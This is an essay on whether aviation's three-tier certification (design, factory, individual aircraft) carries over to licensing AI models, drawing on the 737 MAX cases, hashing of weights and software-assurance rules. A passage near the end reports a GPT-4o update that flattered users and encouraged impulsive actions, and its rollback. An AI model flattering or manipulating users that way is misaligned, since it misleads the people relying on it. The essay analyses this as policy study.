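# Design approval and unit approval for AI models: what aviation's certificates mean when every copy is identical

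## How aviation approves a design, a factory and each aircraft

Aircraft certification is the legal process through which a government decides which aircraft may fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it and gives three separate approvals. A type certificate approves a design. A production certificate approves a manufacturer's system for building copies of that design. An airworthiness certificate approves one finished aircraft. The separation makes sense for aircraft because a factory can build a sound design badly, and a well-built aircraft can wear out. A trained AI model is a set of files that a computer can copy exactly, so proposals to license AI models on the FAA's pattern raise the question of whether anything in production and unit approval carries over. The answer depends on what those two approvals do for aircraft, which is somewhat more than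 comparing copies with an original.

Congress set short legal tests in section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The FAA's procedures for applying them are in Part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which the government keeps current online in the eCFR.

| | Type certificate | Production certificate | Airworthiness certificate |
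|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | A design | A manufacturer's quality system for building duplicates | One aircraft |
| Who may apply | Any interested person | A holder of the type certificate or of a supplemental one, or a licensee | The aircraft's registered owner |
| What the FAA must find | The product is properly designed and made, performs properly, and meets the FAA's regulations and minimum standards | Duplicates will conform to the type certificate | The aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation |
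| Transfer | The holder may sell or license it | The holder may not transfer it | It passes with the aircraft |

The transfer rules help show what the FAA is approving with each certificate. A company can sell a type certificate, presumably because a design stays the same whoever owns it, but it cannot sell a production certificate, because the FAA has approved that particular organization, with its own inspectors, suppliers and procedures.

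### The design

A type design is a set of documents. Under section 21.31, it includes the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, and information on the dimensions, materials and processes that define its structural strength. Because it covers processes, the design already includes part of the method of manufacture. It also includes the airworthiness limitations, which set, for example, when an operator must replace or inspect a part. Finally, it includes any other data needed to judge later products of the same type by comparison, so the type design also serves as the standard for checking copies.

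Under section 21.41, a type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance, and any other conditions that the FAA's rules prescribe for the product. Operating limitations cover matters such as weight, speed, loading and permitted maneuvers, and pilots find them in the flight manual. The FAA therefore approves a design for use within stated limits, and the type certificate gives no assurance about flight outside them. For example, an aircraft that is safe at its approved weight may be dangerous above it.

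To get the certificate, an applicant submits the type design with test reports and computations. The FAA must find that the design and the product meet the applicable requirements, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety where they do not. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so the FAA can refuse an aircraft that meets every specific rule. If existing standards do not adequately address a novel or unusual design feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

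Much of the evidence about a design comes from flight tests. For most aircraft, the tests of reliability and proper functioning last at least 150 hours, or 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft. Before the FAA tests an aircraft, the applicant must normally show that its materials, parts and assembly match the type design, and then leave it unaltered until the test. Conformity therefore matters even before a production line exists, because a flight test is evidence about a design only if the aircraft tested matches that design.

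The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) outlines seven phases, in which the reviews of the design and the factory overlap. A manufacturer applies for design approval and manufacturing approval at the beginning. The FAA audits the factory in the phase before the flight tests, but it still issues the type certificate before the other two certificates.

### The factory

To issue a production certificate, the FAA has to find that duplicates will conform, although most of them do not exist yet. It bases this prediction on the manufacturer's quality system, which section 21.137 divides into fifteen elements.

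The manufacturer must control its processes, inspect and test what it makes, calibrate its measuring equipment, and keep nonconforming parts separate from the rest. It must make discarded parts unusable so that nobody can install them later. It must also ensure that suppliers' goods meet its requirements, and keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical components.

Other elements of the quality system would matter even if the factory's machines never made a mistake. The manufacturer must make sure that the line works from the current approved drawings. It must also receive reports of failures in service and help the holder of the design approval decide whether to change the design or the maintenance instructions. It needs a procedure for handling a "quality escape", a product that has left the quality system without conforming to its design data, and it must name an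 accountable manager with authority over production. The FAA approves the manual that describes all this, and the manufacturer must tell the FAA immediately about any change to the system that may affect conformity.

FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that, in return, a production certificate holder can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". The FAA may still inspect the aircraft but does not have to. A company that builds under a type certificate alone must give the FAA a statement of conformity for each aircraft and make the aircraft available for inspection. The FAA issues the airworthiness certificate only after inspecting the aircraft and finding that it conforms and is in condition for safe operation. The FAA warns of delays under this arrangement because its resources are limited, and it normally stops these inspections six months after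 it issues the type certificate, by which time the manufacturer should have a production certificate.

Factory approval replaces the regulator's inspection of each aircraft, but the manufacturer must still inspect what it builds. It flight-tests every aircraft with or without a production certificate, except that a certificate holder need not test aircraft it exports unassembled. To back this reliance on the manufacturer, the U.S. Code makes a production certificate holder liable for up to $1,000,000 for each nonconforming aircraft it knowingly presents for a first airworthiness certificate.

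### The aircraft

An aircraft must pass two tests to get an airworthiness certificate. It must conform to its approved design, and it must be in condition for safe operation. The second test concerns the aircraft's physical state, since an aircraft can have every part the drawings call for and still have a corroded skin or a leaking fuel line.

The difference grows as an aircraft ages. A standard airworthiness certificate has no fixed expiry date. It stays effective while the aircraft remains on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow the FAA's rules, so its approval depends on how people treat it for decades after it leaves the factory. An applicant for a used aircraft's certificate must show that the aircraft conforms to an approved design and to the applicable airworthiness directives, which are FAA orders to correct an unsafe condition in a product. A qualified person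 must also have inspected the aircraft and found it airworthy.

The FAA does not always issue these certificates itself. It can authorize a group inside a manufacturer to issue them on its behalf, and Boeing has such a group. According to FAA (2026), the agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for both models, in alternating weeks with the FAA. After comparing eight months of results, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates, and it returned the task fully to Boeing on July 20, 2026. This is about as close as we can expect to get to a trial comparing unit approval by a regulator with unit approval by a manufacturer. The evidence is weaker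 than it could be because the FAA's announcement gave no figures and Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was watching.

### Changes to an approved design

Manufacturers keep changing their designs after approval, and Part 21 classifies each change by its effect rather than its size. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, so altering a single dimension could be a major change if it weakened a spar.

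For a minor change, a manufacturer can use an approval method that the FAA has accepted and submit the supporting data later. For a major change, it must supply the data and show that both the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially all of its compliance investigation, the applicant needs a new type certificate. Changes are classified separately for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, so a change that is minor for airworthiness can still be an "acoustical change" if it may make the aircraft louder.

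A company that wants to make a major change to another company's aircraft design must apply for a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the FAA's approval of the change together with the existing type certificate. The applicant must show that the altered product meets the requirements, even if the original met them and the new equipment works well by itself. The holder of the original certificate can either apply for a supplemental certificate or amend the original.

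A changed product must generally meet the standards in force on the date of the application for the change, but the applicant can often rely on older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. Under section 21.101 of the eCFR, a change is automatically significant if the product does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change in the context of all previous relevant ones, which gives some protection against small changes adding up to a significant one.

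The Boeing 737 shows how extensively a type certificate can be amended. On March 8, 2017, the FAA granted an amended type certificate for the 737-8, the first of the 737 MAX family. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the 737.

### The door plug and MCAS

Two well-known failures in the MAX family fall on opposite sides of the line between design and production.

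On January 5, 2024, a Boeing 737-9 flying as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 lost a door plug while climbing through about 14,830 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit opening in the fuselage when the seating layout does not require the exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The fullest account is *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States.

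In the design, four bolts keep the plug from sliding upward off its stops. All four were missing from this aircraft when Boeing delivered it. Over earlier flights, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, too little for a routine preflight inspection to detect, and it eventually came free.

On September 1, 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. By the morning of September 18, Boeing personnel had removed the bolts and opened the plug so that a supplier's mechanics could reach the rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and called for a quality inspection afterward, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug without the bolts on the evening of September 19, and a photograph from that evening shows empty holes at the three bolt positions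 in view. On September 20, a quality inspector gave the final signoff on the related job. She told investigators that this involved checking the signatures for the rivet work but not looking at the airplane, where interior panels already covered the plug. None of the employees who gave information to the NTSB said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

A search of Boeing's records found 62 documented openings or removals of door plugs since 2018, all with removal records, but such a search can't find openings that nobody recorded. Stronger evidence of a wider problem comes from the removal procedure, which had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. So although only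 one aircraft departed from its design, the cause lay in the production system that was supposed to make it unnecessary for the FAA to inspect each unit.

More inspection at the end of the production line would probably not have helped. When Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023, the FAA alone had been issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX for four years. It approved this aircraft without noticing that four bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall. A record of the plug's removal would have sent an inspector there at the right moment, and the inspector could have found that the bolts were missing.

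The earlier accidents involved a design fault. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic flight-control function that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would feel to pilots like the previous generation of 737 (Fortune, 2020). MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave faulty data and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

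A failed sensor is a fault in one aircraft, but the decision to let one failed sensor push the nose down was part of the design, so every aircraft that Boeing built faithfully to that design had the same weakness. Boeing also assumed that pilots, most of whom did not know about MCAS, would be able to overcome a malfunction, according to congressional findings reported by Business Jet Traveler. It had some evidence against this assumption in 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation during development. The House committee's final report, prepared by its majority staff, blamed both Boeing's design work and the FAA's certification of the aircraft.

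The FAA's decision in 2019 to take back the issuing of airworthiness certificates probably had more to do with lost trust in Boeing than with any hope of finding the flaw on the production line. An inspector comparing a new 737 MAX with its type design would have had no reason to object to MCAS, which was part of that design. The direct remedy was to change the design, and by September 2020 the FAA had tentatively approved several changes. The U.S. Code also requires applicants for a type certificate for large transport airplanes to disclose the failure modes of any system that alters the flight path without a command from the crew, a description that closely fits MCAS.

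The two cases overlap somewhat. The door plug failure began in the factory, but the NTSB recommended better procedures and also an improved plug design for both new aircraft and those already in service. Designers can sometimes make a factory's mistakes less dangerous. Conformity checks don't help in the same way with a bad design, because a factory that follows the design more closely also reproduces its flaw more reliably.

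### The parts of a deployed AI system

People use the term "AI model" for a deployed system with several parts. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, the automated process that fits it to data. They are stored in files, and the model uses them to compute its outputs. The number format is how a computer represents each weight, in particular how many bits it uses. The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the weights and return the outputs. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer, whoever offers the system to users, places before the user's text. Safety filters are separate programs or models that block or reroute certain inputs or outputs. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns at a task. Two companies can run identical weights while differing in all the other parts.

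## The argument that identical copies leave nothing to inspect

Of all these parts, the weights are the easiest to copy perfectly, and this suggests an argument for dropping two of aviation's three approvals. It has three premises:

1. Production and airworthiness certificates exist to catch departures from an approved design.
2. A computer can copy weights without any departure, and a hash proves that it has done so. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes.)
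3. The weights fix the behavior that the approval concerns.

If all this is true, then once a regulator has approved the weights, the other two certificates have nothing left to find.

No published author seems to make the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction. *Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest. It proposes licensing the most capable AI models through a process based mainly on the FAA's type certification. A developer would need authorization before a large training run. During training, the regulator would set requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet them. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the legal conditions for deployment and instructions for continued safety. Nothing in this outline corresponds to approving a factory or a single copy. The proposal also describes weights as numbers that determine a model's behavior,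 which labs store in what amounts to a single file, sometimes in several copies. But it uses these facts to argue for protecting the file from theft, and since it attaches conditions to deployment, it presumably doesn't treat the weights as the only thing that matters.

### What the two certificates look for

To receive an airworthiness certificate, an aircraft must match its design and be in condition for safe operation. The claim that production and airworthiness certificates exist to catch departures from the design is roughly right for production certificates, but it leaves out this second test. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, lists checking for safe condition among the purposes of aviation testing, and the eCFR's *Applicability and definitions* extends the test to engines, propellers and individual parts.

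A defender of the argument could reply that a file has little physical condition to test. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, called software "pure design". He argued that hardware had long been unreliable mainly because its components failed physically at random, whereas software fails only because of design faults, which come from human error. A trained model fits this description imperfectly, because nobody wrote its weights. Still, a file of weights doesn't corrode, and if a failing disk damages it, a hash will reveal the damage.

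I think this reply works for the file, but it doesn't cover the installation that runs it. Chips fail, and people must keep safety filters switched on and up to date. So a model needs less checking for safe condition than an aircraft does, but it still needs some.

### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, works through a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a running value of 256 bits and mixes each block into that value through a fixed series of additions, shifts and logical operations. The value after the last block is the hash, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Flipping a single bit anywhere in the file typically changes about half the bits of the hash.

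The check takes little time. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and its developer stores each in one byte, making a file of 1.05 terabytes. A computer that reads and hashes one gigabyte per second needs 1,050 seconds, or 17.5 minutes. If the developer splits the file into ten pieces and publishes a hash for each, ten computers can do the job in under two minutes. The check is also far more thorough than any inspection of an aircraft, because the computer reads every bit of the file. On the Alaska Airlines 737, a finished cabin wall hid the fact that bolts were missing.

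A damaged copy has about a 1 in 2^256 chance (roughly 1 in 10^77) of matching the approved hash by accident. Someone trying to pass off a different file as the approved one faces about the same odds on each attempt. A dishonest developer who prepares both the approved file and its substitute has an easier task, because any matching pair will do, but should still expect to need around 2^128 attempts (about 3 × 10^38), far more than any computer could make. These figures assume that nobody finds a weakness in the hash function, as researchers have in some older ones.

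Unlike an aircraft drawing, a hash allows no tolerances, and in this respect it is stricter than a regulator would want. The hash changes even if an engineer saves exactly the same numbers in a different file layout. An inspector also can't tell from a mismatch whether one bit flipped or the model was completely retrained.

The more serious limitation is that a hash covers only the file that somebody hashed. An operator could keep the approved file on a disk for inspectors while its servers use a different one to answer users. To rule this out, a regulator needs evidence of what the running machine has loaded, which is much harder to get. So the claim about perfect copying holds for stored files but doesn't yet establish anything about the model a user reaches.

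### Whether the weights fix the behavior

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the behavior of a model in use before it replaced the weights. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, had produced a sycophantic version that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce much of the harm quickly, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. If the weights alone determined the behavior, the edit would have been pointless. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of the edit's effect, but its decision to restore the earlier version suggests that a prompt could undo only part of what training had done.

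A more defensible claim is that the weights fix how a model responds to a given input if the software and settings around it also stay the same. But the system prompt is part of the input, filters can block what goes in or comes out, and a scaffold determines whether an output is text on a screen or a command that a computer carries out. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related point, calling the model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. That doesn't mean regulators should simply regulate uses instead, which Carnegie thinks can be just as onerous and often much more so.

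Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They point out that a phishing email is just a regular email. The web page it links to or the file attached to it makes it malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees either. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails. On this view, even if two entire deployed systems matched perfectly, that wouldn't show that both were safe, because one might be serving a marketing department and the other a fraudster.

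Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions within misuse. For example, child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train the model itself to refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket statements, since some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. This seems right to me, and it bears fairly directly on approval. A finding that a model will recite copyrighted text it has memorized is largely about the weights and so is relevant to every copy, while a finding that a hospital can safely rely on the model's advice is about one installation.

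I think the argument for dropping the other two certificates fails mainly because it needs an approved object that is both easy to copy exactly and sufficient to determine behavior. The weights are easy to copy exactly, but they don't determine behavior on their own. Approving the whole deployed system instead would cover much more of what determines behavior. But it would be harder to establish that copies are identical, because the regulator would have to compare hardware, live settings and frequently edited prompts as well as one large file.

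### A machine that duplicates aircraft

Inspection would still be necessary even if copying were perfect, so the trouble does not lie only in the details of today's software. Imagine a machine that duplicates aircraft atom by atom. An airline puts in one 737 and gets out another with every rivet in the same place. The regulator could stop looking for bad workmanship in the copies, but four things would still need checking.

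One question is whether the operator copied the right original. If somebody copied the aircraft that lost its door plug, every copy would be missing the same four bolts. The copies would match the original exactly, but none would match the design. Even a sound original could be a bad choice, since a copy of an aircraft that has finished 300 hours of flight tests would start with 300 hours of wear. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they produce several candidate versions, because somebody has to confirm that the version they release is the one they tested. If the developer records the hash of the wrong file, every copy of that file will pass the hash check.

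An inspector can also check how the operator has configured the copy. The machine reproduces the original aircraft's seats, radios and fuel load, but airlines will soon change all of them. Companies that start from the same model weights likewise add their own prompts, filters and tools.

Copies also degrade, so two identical aircraft start to differ once one flies from a salty coast and the other from a desert. A model's weights don't wear, but the conditions they are used in change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mostly older people, so the patients who arrive no longer resemble those in the data the developers used. Nobody has touched the system yet, but the tests that supported its approval have become less relevant. The provider then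 retrains the model overnight for about a month, and the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. The provider insists that it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

Finally, people can use identical copies differently. A duplicate aircraft needs the same operating limits as the original, and a model that one firm approved for drafting letters may be a poor choice for sorting patients.

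The machine would save a regulator a lot of work, and file copying can do the same. Both eliminate random differences between units, which are much of what factory inspectors look for. But any flaw in the original would be in every copy.

### How shared defects change the risk

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 units, each with a 1% chance of being defective, so the expected number of defective units is 10. If defects arise independently, as when a worker occasionally forgets a bolt, the actual number will usually be close to 10. If instead all the units share one design, which has a 1% chance of being defective, there is a 99% chance that no unit is defective and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

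| | Independent defects | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bad units | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of no bad units | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are bad | Practically zero | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of bad units typically falls from its average. For independent defects it is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1. For a shared defect it is 1,000 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 99.5. Real fleets fall between these extremes because aircraft share a design but also have their own faults. If the correlation between any two units is r, the variance is 1 + 999r times its value for independent defects. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

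The two cases have the same expected number of bad units, but there are good reasons to care about how much the number could vary. An airline can replace ten grounded aircraft much more easily than a thousand, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy of a model can use it against all the others.

Inspecting every unit is useful when defects are independent, because each inspection can find something the previous ones couldn't. But if all copies share a defect, running the same test on a second copy adds nothing. It then makes sense to spend the effort on one thorough examination of the design, where missing a defect does much more harm because every copy has it. Perfect copying therefore makes the type certificate more important.

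Engineers of safety-critical systems have dealt with the problem of identical copies for decades. They often install duplicates of a component so that one can take over if another fails. This helps only if the two don't fail together. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, explain that identical mechanical parts can give this protection, but identical software with identical inputs gives none. The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems with the same hardware and software. The same numeric overflow shut down the backup and then the active system, and the rocket was lost.

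Ashmore and colleagues describe two main ways to tolerate such faults. Engineers can feed different data to identical copies, for example from sensors in different places, though properly working sensors on one aircraft tend to give similar readings. Or separate teams can write different programs for the same job. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and the programs had more faults in common than independent errors would have produced. Using different programs therefore helps, but less than it would if their faults were independent. Differences between units can protect against shared faults, which is a little awkward for a certification scheme whose conformity inspectors treat such differences as defects.

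### What one copy's record shows about the others

Identical copies do have an advantage, because experience with one is evidence about all of them. According to Littlewood, it is uncertain when a program will fail because nobody knows which inputs will make it fail or which inputs it will receive. Copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so if 1,000 copies each run for 1,000 hours under the same conditions without failure, the program has a record of a million hours without failure.

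This pooling can greatly reduce the time needed to demonstrate reliability. If a program fails at a constant average rate, an assessor needs about 3 divided by that rate in failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Littlewood gives a requirement of fewer than one failure per billion hours for flight-critical avionics, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. Running continuously, 1,000 copies would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours, while a million copies would need 125 days. Ordinary testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. For the computerized protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, an analysis found that one failure per 1,000 demands would be good enough. About 3,000 failure-free demands would support that figure.

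The calculation assumes that past inputs were a fair sample of future ones and that each run counts as a separate test. A million copies answering homework questions may reveal very little about how a copy will perform in a hospital. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that treating runs as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. When runs resemble one another, software with an unacceptably high true probability of failure can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

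A long service record does not rule out rare failures, as an incident in June 2020 shows. As a China Airlines Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this type. By the same arithmetic, 8.7 million failure-free flights would justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 2.9 million. A failure soon afterward would therefore not have been very surprising.

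Another way to gain confidence is to argue that a program has no relevant faults. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose a theory of certification in which the certifier gains some level of confidence from checks during development that the software is fault-free, then uses it to derive a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. If an assessor is 90% confident that a program is fault-free, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, however many identical copies run and for however long. I doubt this helps much with current language models, since hardly anyone would claim that one has no faults.

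A regulator could also release copies gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving vehicles, in which the size of each deployment stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of failure-free operation over the next period. At first, an undiscovered fault can affect only a few vehicles, and each safe period justifies a larger fleet. After a software update, experience with the old version supports the new one only if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement.

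All of this depends on knowing which systems count as copies of each other. Ferrario finds no explicit test for this in the EU's AI Act, so after a serious incident with one system, the authorities may have no clear basis for deciding whether to extend a warning or withdrawal to another. He proposes treating two systems as the same if they have the same function, the same requirements for trustworthy operation and the same level of performance against those requirements. Two systems with identical weights can therefore count as different. The proposal is conceptual and Ferrario hasn't tested it on real audits, but it fits the problem better than comparing hashes because it addresses when evidence from one system is relevant to another.

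### Fixing every copy at once

The GPT-4o episode shows the power and limits of central control over the copies. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a flaw in the default personality could reach a huge number of users within days.

Checking each server for conformity wouldn't have helped, because the flaw was in the version that OpenAI had chosen to release. In the company's review, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go ahead, which it later said was the wrong call. Its early assessment was that several changes, including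 a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. The case also exposes a weakness in service records, which count only the failures that someone recognizes. Many users enjoy flattery and may not see it as a failure.

The repair was fast by aviation's standards. Airworthiness directives can cover aircraft that already have certificates, as the National Academies note, but someone then has to do the work on each one. OpenAI ran the model on servers it controlled, so it could replace the faulty version for everyone without users doing anything. It started the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On April 29, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported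 that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. For some hours, people using the same product under the same name were therefore getting different models.

OpenAI had an earlier version with a track record. A newly written fix is riskier because, as Littlewood noted, attempts to repair software commonly introduce new faults, and a central update would deliver those faults to everyone too.

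Central repair also works only for copies the developer hosts. If the model's weights have been published or stolen, the developer can't replace the copies other people hold and may not know where they are. A regulator would then be worse placed than the FAA, which at least has a register of the aircraft its directives cover.

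## How regulators already treat exact copies of software

Regulators dealt with identical copies of software long before large AI models existed. Medical devices, aircraft, cars, voting machines and slot machines all run on software that anyone with the file can copy exactly. Their regulators worry fairly little about copying errors, but they still want some assurance about the individual machine. The kind of assurance depends on what they expect to go wrong with that machine.

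### Copying and changing medical device software

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device makers, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), comes closest to official support for dropping inspection of copies. "Software manufacturing consists of reproduction that can be easily verified," the agency wrote. The difficulty is in getting the original to meet all its specifications, not in making thousands of copies that work exactly like it.

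The FDA wanted manufacturers to control software development even more tightly than hardware development, because software is complex, people can change it quickly, and a small change in one place can cause a serious problem elsewhere.

The FDA analyzed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced when someone changed the software after its initial production and distribution. These figures are old, and they don't show that changing software is riskier than writing it, since the FDA didn't count the changes that went well. But they do show the limits of approving only the first version, because in most of these software recalls the defect wasn't in that version.

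The FDA still requires some checks beyond those on the original copy. A manufacturer that uses software to automate production, labeling or distribution must validate that software for its purpose. So if a machine loads a program onto thousands of infusion pumps, the manufacturer has to show that the loading software works, even if nobody examines the program in each pump. Design validation typically includes tests at a user's site. A manufacturer that buys software must establish that the software works for the intended use, whatever testing the supplier has done. A company that builds a medical device around somebody else's AI model would have much the same duty.

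The 2002 document is still mostly current. On February 2, 2026, a new quality rule replaced most of the regulation it explains with an international standard, ISO 13485. The FDA considers the standard's requirements, taken together, substantially similar to the old ones. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), issued the next day, replaces only the 2002 document's section on software that manufacturers use for production and quality management. For software in the devices themselves, it refers readers to the 2002 guidance. The passage on copying therefore remains the agency's advice, although neither guidance document is binding.

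### Aviation's focus on development

Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a software standard that the industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that an aircraft's software meets the regulations. A company that chooses this way must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA lists the 2017 document as active.

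Safety engineers assign each of the software's functions a level based on how severe a failure would be. The FAA's table of levels runs from A, the most demanding, to D. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet in planning, writing, verifying and controlling the software. For each objective, the standard describes activities that can meet it and the evidence that would show it has been met. For example, developers write down what the software must do, then show that the code does it and that their tests cover it.

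Most of the assurance therefore comes from how developers made the software and from the records they kept. The FDA takes a similar approach, explaining that most software is too complex to test exhaustively.

Some of the records also become part of the aircraft's type design. For Level D software, these records don't include the source code or the design description, so what the FAA treats as the approved software design depends partly on how much harm the software could do.

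Approval for one installation doesn't automatically carry over to another, even if the software is identical. A company reusing unmodified software can rely on the original approval only if the software was developed to a high enough level for its new function. Software developed to Level 2 under DO-178A, an older version of the standard, is acceptable for functions at Levels B, C and D but not at Level A, because its developers didn't do the extra work that Level A requires. The company must also review the software's service history and plan how to resolve any defects that affect safety.

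A trained AI model fits this system badly, because nobody writes its weights line by line to meet a list of requirements. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that the FAA can generally regulate AI on board aircraft under its existing powers, but needs to update its processes for software assurance and testing. Aviation authorities have been drafting separate rules for learned models.

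### Loading a copy onto one aircraft

Mechanics can install some aircraft software, called field-loadable software, without removing the computer that runs it. The FAA asks for three safeguards. The software must be protected against corruption and partial loading, with stronger protection for more critical software. It must be possible to verify the software's part number once it is in the equipment. And it should be impossible to turn on the loading function by accident during a flight.

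A typical installation goes roughly as follows. The aircraft's approved configuration lists a part number for the software in each computer. A mechanic connects a loading device and transfers the file. The computer calculates a check value from what it has received and rejects the load if this differs from the value that came with the file. The mechanic then reads the part number back from the computer, compares it with the aircraft's list, and records the work.

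The check value and the part number catch different mistakes. If the transfer stops halfway, the part number may already be in place, but the check value will be wrong. If the mechanic loads an exact copy of last year's version, the check value will be right, and the mistake will show only when someone compares the part number with the record of what belongs on that aircraft.

A program may also depend on separate configuration data, which DO-178C calls a parameter data item. Engineers can use the same program to control different engines or airframes by giving it different values. The FAA wants developers who have no established process for such data to set one up under DO-178C. The FAA also allows for software that users can modify. Developers must develop the modifiable part to at least the level that applies to the software as a whole, because a user's change could otherwise introduce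 a weakness into a critical function.

### Missing data and a shared weakness

In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport aircraft crashed near Seville, Spain. Engine parameter data were reportedly missing after a software installation. Engine control software may use such data to interpret sensor readings, so a sound program can miscalculate an engine's state if the data are missing.

On that account, the fault lay in the configuration of this aircraft. The program itself could have been an exact copy of the approved one, in which case hashing it would have found nothing wrong. As with the four missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737, the finished aircraft lacked something the design called for. An inventory of everything the engines needed might have caught the omission. Comparing one aircraft with another would be less reliable, because the correct values can differ between engines.

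Designers can also design an engine's controller not to start without its data, so that a mistake during installation causes a delay on the ground instead of an emergency in the air. The same precaution would make sense for an AI deployment, where the operator could set the system to reject all requests until its safety filter is running.

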